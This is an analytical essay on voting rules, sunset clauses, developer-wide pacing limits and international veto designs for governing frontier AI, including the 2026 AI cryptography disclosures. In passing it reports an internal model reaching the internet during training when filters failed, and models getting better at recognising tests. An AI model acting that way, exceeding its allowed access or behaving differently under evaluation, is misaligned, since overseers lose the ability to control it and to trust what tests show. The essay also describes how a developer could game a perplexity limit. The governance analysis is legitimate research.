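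The right rule solves the problem here because the governments are alike before the trial. Each expects an equal share of the total, so if they trust the later vote to maximise that total, they support the trial exactly when it is worthwhile. This no longer holds when some governments learn their position before others. If a government already knows it will lose, it votes to stop, no matter how much the others could still learn.

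### Coming back down

A sunset clause makes permission expire on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. This shifts the burden of winning a vote from opponents of deployment to its supporters. The clause helps when harm builds up slowly and nobody feels responsible for reopening the question.

The level that applies if renewal fails matters as much as the expiry date. Suppose that in the five-party example party 10 proposes a level for the coming year, the others can only accept or reject it, and rejection means complete withdrawal. Party 4 prefers any level below 8 to level 0, so party 10 can propose a level just under 8 and win by three votes to two, although a majority would rather have 4. If rejection instead returned the level to 3, an earlier step, party 4 would accept nothing above 5. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described this effect in 1978. A cautious-looking default of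 withdrawal therefore strengthens whoever writes the proposal, unless the other parties can amend it or renewal takes more votes. If renewal took four votes, party 10 would need party 2, which accepts only levels below 4.

Making deployment easier to reverse than to expand also has a drawback, because false alarms can cause needless withdrawals. Suppose each of five parties gets a false alarm in 5% of months. If any one of them can force a withdrawal, there will be a needless one in 23% of months. If it takes two, as under Weitzman's rule, that falls to about 2%. A real danger that each party notices with probability 84% would still alarm at least two of them 99.7% of the time. These figures assume that alarms are independent. *Resourced Authority* puts more weight on stability and requires less support to keep an agent running than to start it, which suits the reversible harms its rule is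 meant for.

### Steps that can't be undone

None of this works if the parties can't reverse the step. If the three governments in the first example could not withdraw the capability after the trial month, each would expect to lose 11 over the eleven months instead of gaining 0.25. The trial would still show who gains and who loses, but nobody could use the result. Irreversibility also weakens Gans's argument for speed, which he says in his abstract is stronger when adoption is reversible. In a commentary, Gans (2024) calls for institutional and infrastructure reforms to make AI adoption more reversible.

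Expiry dates can also tempt developers to take irreversible steps. A developer that expects to lose the next renewal vote could publish its model's weights beforehand, and the vote could then no longer withdraw access. The parties should therefore treat publication as a separate step that needs its own approval, even if the model is already widely available through the developer's servers. The evidence for that step has to come from tests and from forms of access that someone can still switch off.

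### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Encryption protects payments and private messages because certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. By 2026 AI models had become good enough at mathematics to find shortcuts for solving such problems. AI companies then faced an irreversible step that involved knowledge instead of a product, because a company can't take back a shortcut once it has published it.

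Publishing is sometimes harmless. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a new digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. In November the company published theoretical results on lattice cryptography, a basis for newer encryption standards, after working with a review group of 21 outside cryptographers. A member of the group said in Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* that nothing had changed for security in practice.

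Other findings stayed secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the US government about unexpectedly fast progress, in private talks that began in the summer. The companies had not broken widely used encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China might steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, wanted such research confined to small teams that coordinated closely with it.

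The findings became public on 2 December, when ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three American agencies responsible for cybersecurity, announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day, Google and Mozilla said they would move away from P-256, a common encryption standard, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* records.

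On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They announced no pause, but they brought forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

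| Party | What it knew | What it decided or influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses and how they found them | Whether to continue the research, and who could see the results |
| US government | What the companies reported | Asked for a pause, and advised on what to disclose and when |
| British government | Enough for a senior official to call the discovery new and valid | No reported role in the decisions |
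| Everyone else who relies on the encryption | From 2 December, that weaknesses existed | When to replace their own encryption |

The companies and the government were setting two levels, one for how far to take the research and one for how widely to share its results. Nobody needed to wait to learn whether the weaknesses were real, but delaying disclosure gave users time to replace vulnerable encryption, a benefit missing from Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The safe level of disclosure rises as users replace it, but doesn't reach full disclosure, because anyone who has stored old encrypted messages could still use a published attack to read them.

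The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, treats the two levels differently, supporting careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies but opposing slowing research. She argues that cryptographers trust a system because it has survived open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited the argument in their joint statement, also have an interest in it.

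The argument is strongest for research that discovers a weakness, since that is what produced the warning, and for research that tests the replacement standards. It is weaker for research that turns a known weakness into a working attack, because the advice to replace the encryption would stay much the same, while a thief would have something far more valuable to steal. The NSA's request for small, supervised teams would be a reasonable compromise if it covered only research on working attacks. The published accounts don't show which research it covered.

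They also leave most of the affected parties without a say. Hospitals and banks around the world use the same encryption, but two companies and one government controlled what those users could learn about the weakness and when. The government also had a private interest, because an agency that breaks codes can benefit from a weakness that others don't know about. To its credit, it publicly called for the encryption to be replaced, which worked against that interest. Secrecy was hard to avoid at first, since consulting every affected party would have revealed that there was a weakness to find.

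That excuse became weaker after 2 December, when everyone knew that the weaknesses existed. VandeHei reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Outsiders can't judge whether these decisions were right, or ask for a review of one they never heard about. The companies' joint statement gives no date or condition for lifting the restrictions on their findings. A sunset clause could set one without revealing any mathematics. For instance, it could require a new decision in mid-2027, when both companies expect to have replaced their own encryption.

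## Agreements among developers on a common limit

A developer that holds back alone may lose customers to its rivals, but many might accept more restraint if their competitors did too. In one procedure, each developer proposes a limit it would accept if all the others did, and the least demanding proposal binds everyone.

### Why a common commitment helps

Suppose five developers are deciding how long to delay their next models, up to a maximum of six months. Each month of delay costs a developer 10 in lost business. It also reduces a risk they all share, and that reduction is worth 4 to each of the five. If each makes its own pledge, nobody waits, whatever the others pledge, because a month costs the developer 10 and brings it only 4.

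Now suppose all five developers must wait for the shortest delay that any of them proposes. Each developer still loses 10 per month of common delay but now receives 20, a net gain of 10, so all five want the full six months. A developer gains nothing by understating how long it is willing to wait. If the others propose six, six, five and four months, a developer that proposes six waits four months and gains 40. If it proposes one month, everyone waits one month and it gains 10. Proposing a long delay is also safe, because no developer has to wait longer than its rivals.

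Less restraint means a higher level, so this procedure picks the highest report. It is strategy-proof and also passes Li's stricter test of whether honesty is obviously best.

The idea comes from climate policy. Peter Cramton, David MacKay, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argued in *Global Carbon Pricing* (2017) that countries promise too little when each chooses its own pledge, as under the Paris Agreement, because a generous pledge doesn't oblige anyone else to do more. They proposed that countries negotiate a minimum carbon price that all of them would charge. Each could then offer to do more on condition that the others did too. A single price is also simpler to negotiate than a separate emissions cap for each country, since every country can find reasons for a looser cap.

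Klaus Schmidt and Ockenfels tested this argument in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (2021). Participants with different costs and benefits negotiated contributions to a public good, and nobody had to take part or commit to anything. In one version, each participant made an individual commitment, as in the Paris Agreement. In another, the group negotiated a package of commitments tailored to each member, as countries attempted with the Kyoto Protocol. In the third, the group negotiated one uniform commitment for all. Schmidt and Ockenfels ran the negotiations with and without enforcement, so some agreements depended on the participants' own interest in keeping them.

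The uniform commitment produced the most cooperation in both cases and benefited more from enforcement than the other two did. This is encouraging, because large differences between the parties should make a uniform commitment hard to agree on. But the experiment measured everyone's contributions in the same unit, and AI developers have no such unit yet.

### Where it breaks down

A single reluctant developer can set the limit for all. Suppose one of the five is short of money, so that a month's delay costs it 25 instead of 10. A month of common delay would leave it 5 worse off, so it proposes none and nobody waits. The other four could go ahead without it, and each would gain 6 a month. They would do better to pay it 5 a month between them to take part, since each would then gain 8.75. Cramton and colleagues suggested payments to poorer countries for the same reason. But developers with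 ordinary costs would then have a reason to claim high ones, as with any compensation for reported losses.

Staying outside is tempting even for a developer with ordinary costs. If the other four wait without it, it gains 16 a month, compared with 10 as a member. The four could threaten to abandon the agreement unless everyone joins, but the threat is hard to believe because they would still gain by continuing without it.

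Requiring every developer to join can keep a pledge from ever taking effect. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. The blog had argued in June that such a pledge never has to be kept, because at least one rival would always refuse.

Members may also cheat. A developer that secretly skips a month of delay saves 10 and loses only 4. If inspectors catch half of all such violations, the fine has to exceed 12 to make cheating unprofitable.

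The procedure also does not restrain a free driver. In the five-party example, party 10 would propose a limit of 10, which would bind everyone because it is the least demanding proposal. The level would therefore be the same as with no agreement. A common commitment helps only when competition has pushed developers past the level they would choose together. Parties that want a lower level than any developer wants need a different procedure.

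### What the companies proposed

In late November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published proposals for limits that would apply to all leading developers. Jakub Pachocki's essay for OpenAI appeared on 22 November. On 30 November Altman and Brockman published a post for OpenAI, and Amodei published the second part of his essay.

| Proposal | What it limits | How to measure it | What lets the limit rise | Who decides | Who enforces |
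|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Development of more capable models | Perplexity and other measurements | A concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Developers jointly | Left open |
| Altman and Brockman | How far AI exceeds people | Perplexity and other evaluations | Proof of sufficient safeguards, starting with monitoring | Society in the end, by a procedure left open | Left open |
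| Amodei | Use of new models to build their successors | Days of waiting, initially 60 to 90 | The end of the waiting period, which an agency may extend | Congress and a qualified agency | Government, by law |
| Amodei | Training and deployment past set points of capability | Thresholds, with no values given | Matching improvements in safety | A qualified agency | Government, by law |

Pachocki gives no figure for the first limit, but he expects trouble at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, where he thinks models will gain new transformative capabilities, though he can't say what they will be. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. He also thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could improve pretraining faster than people learn to monitor the resulting models. His example of a milestone that would justify going further is a successor to today's monitors,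 which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as safety improves and as human capabilities grow. They accept that interpreting the standards will take judgment but don't say who would do it. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that their post gives no number, deadline or arbiter, and no role for government. In May 2023 they had suggested an annual cap on the most powerful AI and an international body like the one for nuclear energy.

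Amodei goes furthest on who decides and who enforces. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that his proposed law would cover only frontier companies and let regulators block releases, training runs or internal uses that posed an unacceptable risk. During the waiting period, a company could still use a much more capable model for safety work. Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory because one company that refuses could endanger the public. His plan removes the need for developers to agree, but someone would still have to choose the thresholds, and regulators would depend on companies for much of their evidence.

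On 29 September, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It relies mainly on self-regulation, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Altman wants to use it as a forum for discussing perplexity. But nobody can enforce it in court, and in Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, enforcement helped uniform commitments the most.

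### Perplexity as a yardstick

Developers can't promise to stop at the same point unless they measure it the same way. Pachocki reports OpenAI's perplexity on the company's internal code, which its rivals don't have. Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December, using different data and units. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. If two developers each promised to stop at 0.70 on their own data, the one with the more predictable data would have to stop first, even if its model was no better. Pachocki admits this problem but expects that companies can find ways to compare their models once they agree to be open.

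Anthropic's figures came with a reply to Pachocki from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

One drawback of loss, as Mowshowitz pointed out, is that it covers only pretraining and misses reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. Pachocki concedes this too, but Kaplan shows how large the effect is. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index developed by the research group Epoch AI.

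| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130 and 140. A cap on computing power could also miss progress. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, so a cap at that figure would not have affected them.

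Another drawback is that a developer can make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer would give up almost nothing by evading a limit this way. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly. Suppose one in 200 of the pieces of text in a test contains a Z, and the model treats each of these as about 500 million times less likely than it should. Since the natural logarithm of 500 million is about 20, its average loss rises by 20/200, or 0.1. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would then have a measured loss of 0.86 and appear well within a limit of 0.80.

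An inspector would notice a missing letter, but a developer could choose a subtler handicap. The least-demanding rule does not discourage this kind of cheating, because it gives developers a reason to be honest about the limit they prefer but not about how close their models are to it.

The last drawback Kaplan describes is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make a model depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments in reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also cites automated tests in which Anthropic's models showed less misalignment as their pretraining grew, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He cautions that these scores are harder to interpret because the models have become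 better at recognising tests.

Pachocki raises a further difficulty in deciding how far apart successive limits should be. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the remaining room for improvement. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 13%. Near the minimum, small reductions in loss can bring large gains in ability, so limits set at equal intervals of loss would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

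A limit on perplexity still gives some protection against abilities that nobody thought to test for, which progress in pretraining can bring. Most tests lack this advantage because developers design them for abilities they already know about, and new models soon reach the top scores. Larsen and colleagues examined a simple version of the limit, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would be good, though less so than other ways of slowing progress, and that it could be part of a better system. They also think it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it at least involves a concrete number.

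Kaplan likewise wants to use loss alongside other measures, namely a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. A limit triggered by either a loss threshold or a capability threshold would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3. Pachocki also proposed "other measurements", so the two are closer than their dispute over perplexity suggests. Kaplan would add outside auditors and a waiting period like Amodei's, but enforcement would depend on the kind of law that Amodei wants.

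Even perfect figures on capability would not show how carefully a rival works. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers some of this information by reporting how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to monitor these figures. But competitors would also learn from them where Anthropic gets its speed, the kind of information it had METR redact.

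### What the pauses can signal

Both companies say they have already held back on their own. OpenAI paused training in September after an internal model connected to the internet during training on 20 September because network filters had failed. Infobae reports that OpenAI resumed training 11 days later. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei says no incident prompted this. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse.

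A pause can show that a developer takes the danger seriously if a less careful developer would lose too much by imitating it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

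The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading. In it, the company disclosed that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", listed this among the risks, and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal penalties, so Tech Trenches believes the company did postpone something. This makes the delay more believable but doesn't establish how much the company lost by it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

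OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence of willingness to hold back than Anthropic's delay. Almost any company would stop to repair a failure that let a model onto the internet, if only to protect itself. Anthropic had no such reason to delay, but its delay is harder for outsiders to check.

Neither pause shows what the company would accept if its rivals did the same. Anthropic's waiting periods give a better indication. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models, and Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. A company that feared falling behind would act this way, accepting a short wait alone and a much longer one if its rivals were bound too. A company that expected the law to hurt its rivals more than itself might do the same.

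The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Waiting 14 days per generation would then add 12 weeks in total. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, or less if companies used the time to prepare the next model in other ways.

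### Cartels, incumbents and outsiders

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for agreeing on a slowdown that would restrict improvements. Amodei had acknowledged in that essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman replied that companies need neither a law nor an exemption to start reassuring the public, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. For instance, OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run, which it can do without consulting anyone.

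Altman's answer works for measures that a company would take alone, but it doesn't cover conditional promises. "I will hold back if you do" is close to what members of a cartel tell one another. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something each company could adopt individually, which is probably safer legally. But if companies choose independently to avoid looking like a cartel, they are again making separate pledges, with the weak incentives that a common commitment was meant to improve. A limit set by law avoids this dilemma because each company can rely on the government to bind the others.

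Limits can also benefit the companies that propose them. Altman and Brockman want standards that don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage, and Amodei wrote that coordination would provide more time without sacrificing commercial advantage. Infobae infers that a company loses its market if it slows down alone, but not if its competitors slow down too. It adds that four of OpenAI's computing contracts commit the company to about $710 billion over several years, 14 times its current annual revenue, so a slower race could be a relief. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that when rules are suited to companies with large legal teams, incumbents get to write them and shut others out.

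Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly answers that objection, since newcomers would face the rules only once they reached the frontier. A company's competitive position may also affect which form of limit it prefers. A fixed ceiling is hardest on the leader, because rivals can catch up while it waits, whereas a waiting period slows every frontier company and better preserves the leader's advantage.

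Such a motive doesn't make a limit harmful, but it is a reason to let others set and check the limit. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but doubts that even compulsory risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for Californian law and another that it treats as its real policy. Some politicians want a stricter limit than any company has proposed. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

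The hardest problem is developers that no agreement covers. Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a wait of 60 to 90 days for each model set American companies back by its full length, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three models. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers partly learn from American models, because slowing American companies would then slow them too. Amodei proposes widening the lead through chip export controls while pursuing coordination with China.

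In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead would seem large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had consistently scored below American ones in evaluations over the previous year, yet commentators kept describing China as catching up or even winning. As long as nobody specifies the required lead, "get ahead first" can justify postponing a common limit indefinitely. American developers could avoid this by naming in advance the lead at which they would accept a given limit, and letting an outside evaluator measure the lead.

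## Votes and vetoes among governments

A law can bind every developer in one country but not their rivals abroad, so limits on a shared capability eventually need an agreement between governments. Powerful governments seldom accept an equal vote on security matters and usually ask for extra votes or a veto.

A government that holds enough votes to stop a decision alone has a blocking share, which can be far less than a majority. Amending the rules of the International Monetary Fund requires 85% of the votes, so the United States can block an amendment with about 16%. But if one member holds 51% and decisions take a simple majority, the other members' combined 49% never changes a result.

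### How Intelsat weighted its votes

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, which the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but it involved other countries because it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union.

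Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The American share was 60.1%, partly because long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico also counted. New members reduced the founders' shares, but the rules guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%, enough to settle ordinary matters alone.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. But for budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% if 60 days passed without agreement. The three non-European allies could then supply it, so the Europeans could delay such decisions but not prevent them.

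In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The voting rule may still have mattered, because members who can foresee the result of a vote have a reason to settle beforehand. The allies accepted American control partly because it was temporary. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

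### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* adapted this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would develop AGI in one joint project and ban frontier training outside the project. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought presents the plan as tentative and expects many details to be wrong.

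Votes would follow ownership of the project.

| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries that follow the project's rules, including non-members | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies, which can't vote | 23% |

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Deploying a model, releasing its weights or changing the goals that developers train into it would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

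The United States could block such a decision alone, because the others could not reach two thirds of the votes without it. Any four founders could also block one, because only five would then be left in favour. Britain, Canada, Japan and Germany could therefore together stop a deployment that the United States wanted, however few votes they had.

The requirement for two thirds of the votes protects the allies less than it seems to, because the United States could at first meet it alone unless the treaty fixed the American share of the votes at 52%. Before any sales, the founders and the countries that follow the rules would own 77% of the project, and the American 52% would be just over two thirds of the voting shares. The project would sell the other 23% in stages, but companies can't vote, so the United States would keep its two thirds until other countries had bought more than another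 1% of the project. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7%.

The allies' real safeguard is therefore the requirement that six founders agree. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, so the United States might be able to deploy a model without any ally's support.

Forethought also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States ignores a vote and seizes the project. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If each leader could use a switch alone, a single government could stop a model, even though deploying it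 would take at least six.

Most of the world would have little say. Forethought accepts that such a small group is unrepresentative and unjust, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to put any international check on the United States. China could join later as an ordinary member. Non-members that stopped training frontier models would receive a share of the profits and access to AI products. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that refused to stop.

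### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that would prevent anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until it is safe to do so, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller ones would not.

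An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, such as tracking chips and proposing new limits, but either council member could veto its decisions. Other governments could join the council's debates if invited, but could vote only if the council admitted them as members.

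Scher and colleagues keep the council small because an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer governments have to consent. They also argue that no agreement can work without these two countries, which lead in AI and could persuade or pressure most others to join.

The United States and China would each also have a veto over individual projects. A training run in the middle range, anywhere in the coalition, could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector at the site had both approved it in writing, and either inspector could refuse or demand changes. This would reassure two governments that distrust each other. It would also let either government hold up a medical model in a third country for reasons unrelated to safety, although the technical body could exempt projects it considered safe.

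These vetoes can work against restraint as well as for it. The ban stays in place unless both governments agree to relax it, but a fixed limit on training becomes less strict as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation when the treaty began. Keeping the limit equally strict would mean lowering the number every year, and either government could refuse.

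The draft would slow the erosion by restricting research on better algorithms. The head of the technical body could also tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so a government that wanted the looser limit would only have to wait.

### Rules built into chips

Both of these plans need governments to keep obeying decisions they dislike. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers chips that would enforce the rules themselves. A tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip would check what the chip was doing and block anything forbidden, such as training a large model that hadn't passed certain safety tests. Changing the rules would take cryptographic signatures from the participating governments. A government could still leave by making ordinary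 chips again, but the others would have time to react.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a few named approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must all sign each change. This prevents one group from using the rules against another. However, even the approver most willing to take risks must agree to a new restriction, and a longer list of approvers is likely to include one willing to take greater risks.

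The alternative is to require k of n votes and give some countries more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on enough votes to block a decision. Otherwise, other countries could vote together to slow down the type of chip that one country mainly uses, or to force a leading developer's government to share its technology.

A voting threshold limits how many countries can each block a change alone. If a change takes 67 of 100 votes, a country needs 34 to block it, so at most two countries can have a veto. If three major powers each hold 25 of the 100 votes and the smaller countries share the rest, giving each power a veto means requiring at least 76 votes for a change. The smaller countries can then also block changes if they all vote together. Naming the countries that must approve a change avoids this side effect. The United Nations Security Council combines the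 two methods, requiring nine of 15 votes and giving only the five permanent members a veto.

Some countries might accept a rule without vetoes because it would let the others restrain a state that became too powerful. Aarne and Petrie think this could appeal to governments unsure whether they will be that state. But the United States and China already have a good idea of where they stand, a problem that also applies to Weitzman's constitutional convention.

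### What happens when nobody agrees

The effect of a veto depends on what happens if the parties make no decision, and designers of chip rules can choose this default freely. In the basic version, each set of rules expires after a few months, and any chip without a newer set stops working. This forces everyone to install updates, but it also lets any approver shut down all the chips by refusing to sign new rules. An approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could then disable everyone else's.

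Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the existing rules. If one signature is enough, nobody can shut down the system, but a country could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needs two of three approvers' signatures, any two can threaten the third with a shutdown. A gentler default would return chips to basic rules that allow small computations and most everyday uses of AI but no frontier research. Aarne and Petrie warn that this would be very hard to build into early versions.

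| Decision | Who can block it alone | What happens after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model under Intelsat for AGI | United States | The model stays undeployed |
| Changing a training limit under the draft treaty | United States or China | The existing limit stays |
| New chip rules, without extensions | Any approver | The chips stop when the existing rules expire |
| New chip rules, if one approver can extend the old ones | Any approver | The existing rules can continue indefinitely |

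The five-party example shows how much the starting point can matter. Suppose party 10 is a government that hosts a leading developer and holds 52% of the votes, while the other four parties hold 12% each. The parties vote on small changes, and raising the level requires the same majority as lowering it. In the last row, each party instead has one vote and Weitzman's rule applies, under which raising the level takes four votes and lowering it takes two.

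| Rule | Final level, starting from 0 | Final level, starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of weighted votes | 10 | 10 |
| Two thirds of weighted votes | 4 | 10 |
| Two thirds of weighted votes and four of the five parties | 2 | 10 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 10 |
| Weitzman's rule | 2 | 2 |

The stricter weighted rules and unanimity keep the level of deployment low only if deployment hasn't begun. Weitzman's rule keeps it low whether or not deployment has begun, because it gives party 10 no veto over reductions, the veto a government with a large AI industry would want most.

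The same asymmetry affects the draft treaty before it takes effect. Either China or the United States can keep AI development unrestricted by declining to sign, whereas once the ban is in force, a veto by either government helps to preserve it.

Governments that distrust one another may still need vetoes before they will join or stay. Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers that can either keep an agreement or break it and race. Keeping it is worth 1 to each. Suppose winning the race is worth 1.5, losing it or causing a catastrophe is worth 0, and the power that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If p is the probability of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth

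1.5 × 0.75 × (1 − p).

Leaving is worth less than staying (1) when p is above 11%, so a power that puts the risk of catastrophe above that level should stay. If the other members outvote it on something important and staying becomes worth only 0.8, it should leave unless it puts the risk above 29%. A veto would protect the power from such votes, making the agreement attractive even to governments that worry less about catastrophe.

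However, any government with a veto can also block changes that would benefit the group as a whole, as the results on payments showed. Vetoes therefore seem most defensible when the group is small and the parties could live with the default for years. The threat of losing trade, as in Intelsat for AGI, can also keep governments in the group, but it works poorly against a country that can build its own chips and models.

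### Does a government speak for its citizens?

All these rules treat a country as if it were one person with consistent wishes. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, tested when that is a good approximation. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each of which votes on how much its own country should pollute. A citizen's benefit is

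a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d vary from person to person. Citizens therefore care what other countries do, and each country's vote affects the others.

The researchers changed how much citizens gained from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how every country's pollution would respond. They tried to predict these results with a simpler model that treated each country as a single decision-maker with the same kind of benefit formula. For comparison, they measured the error from assuming that pollution would not change.

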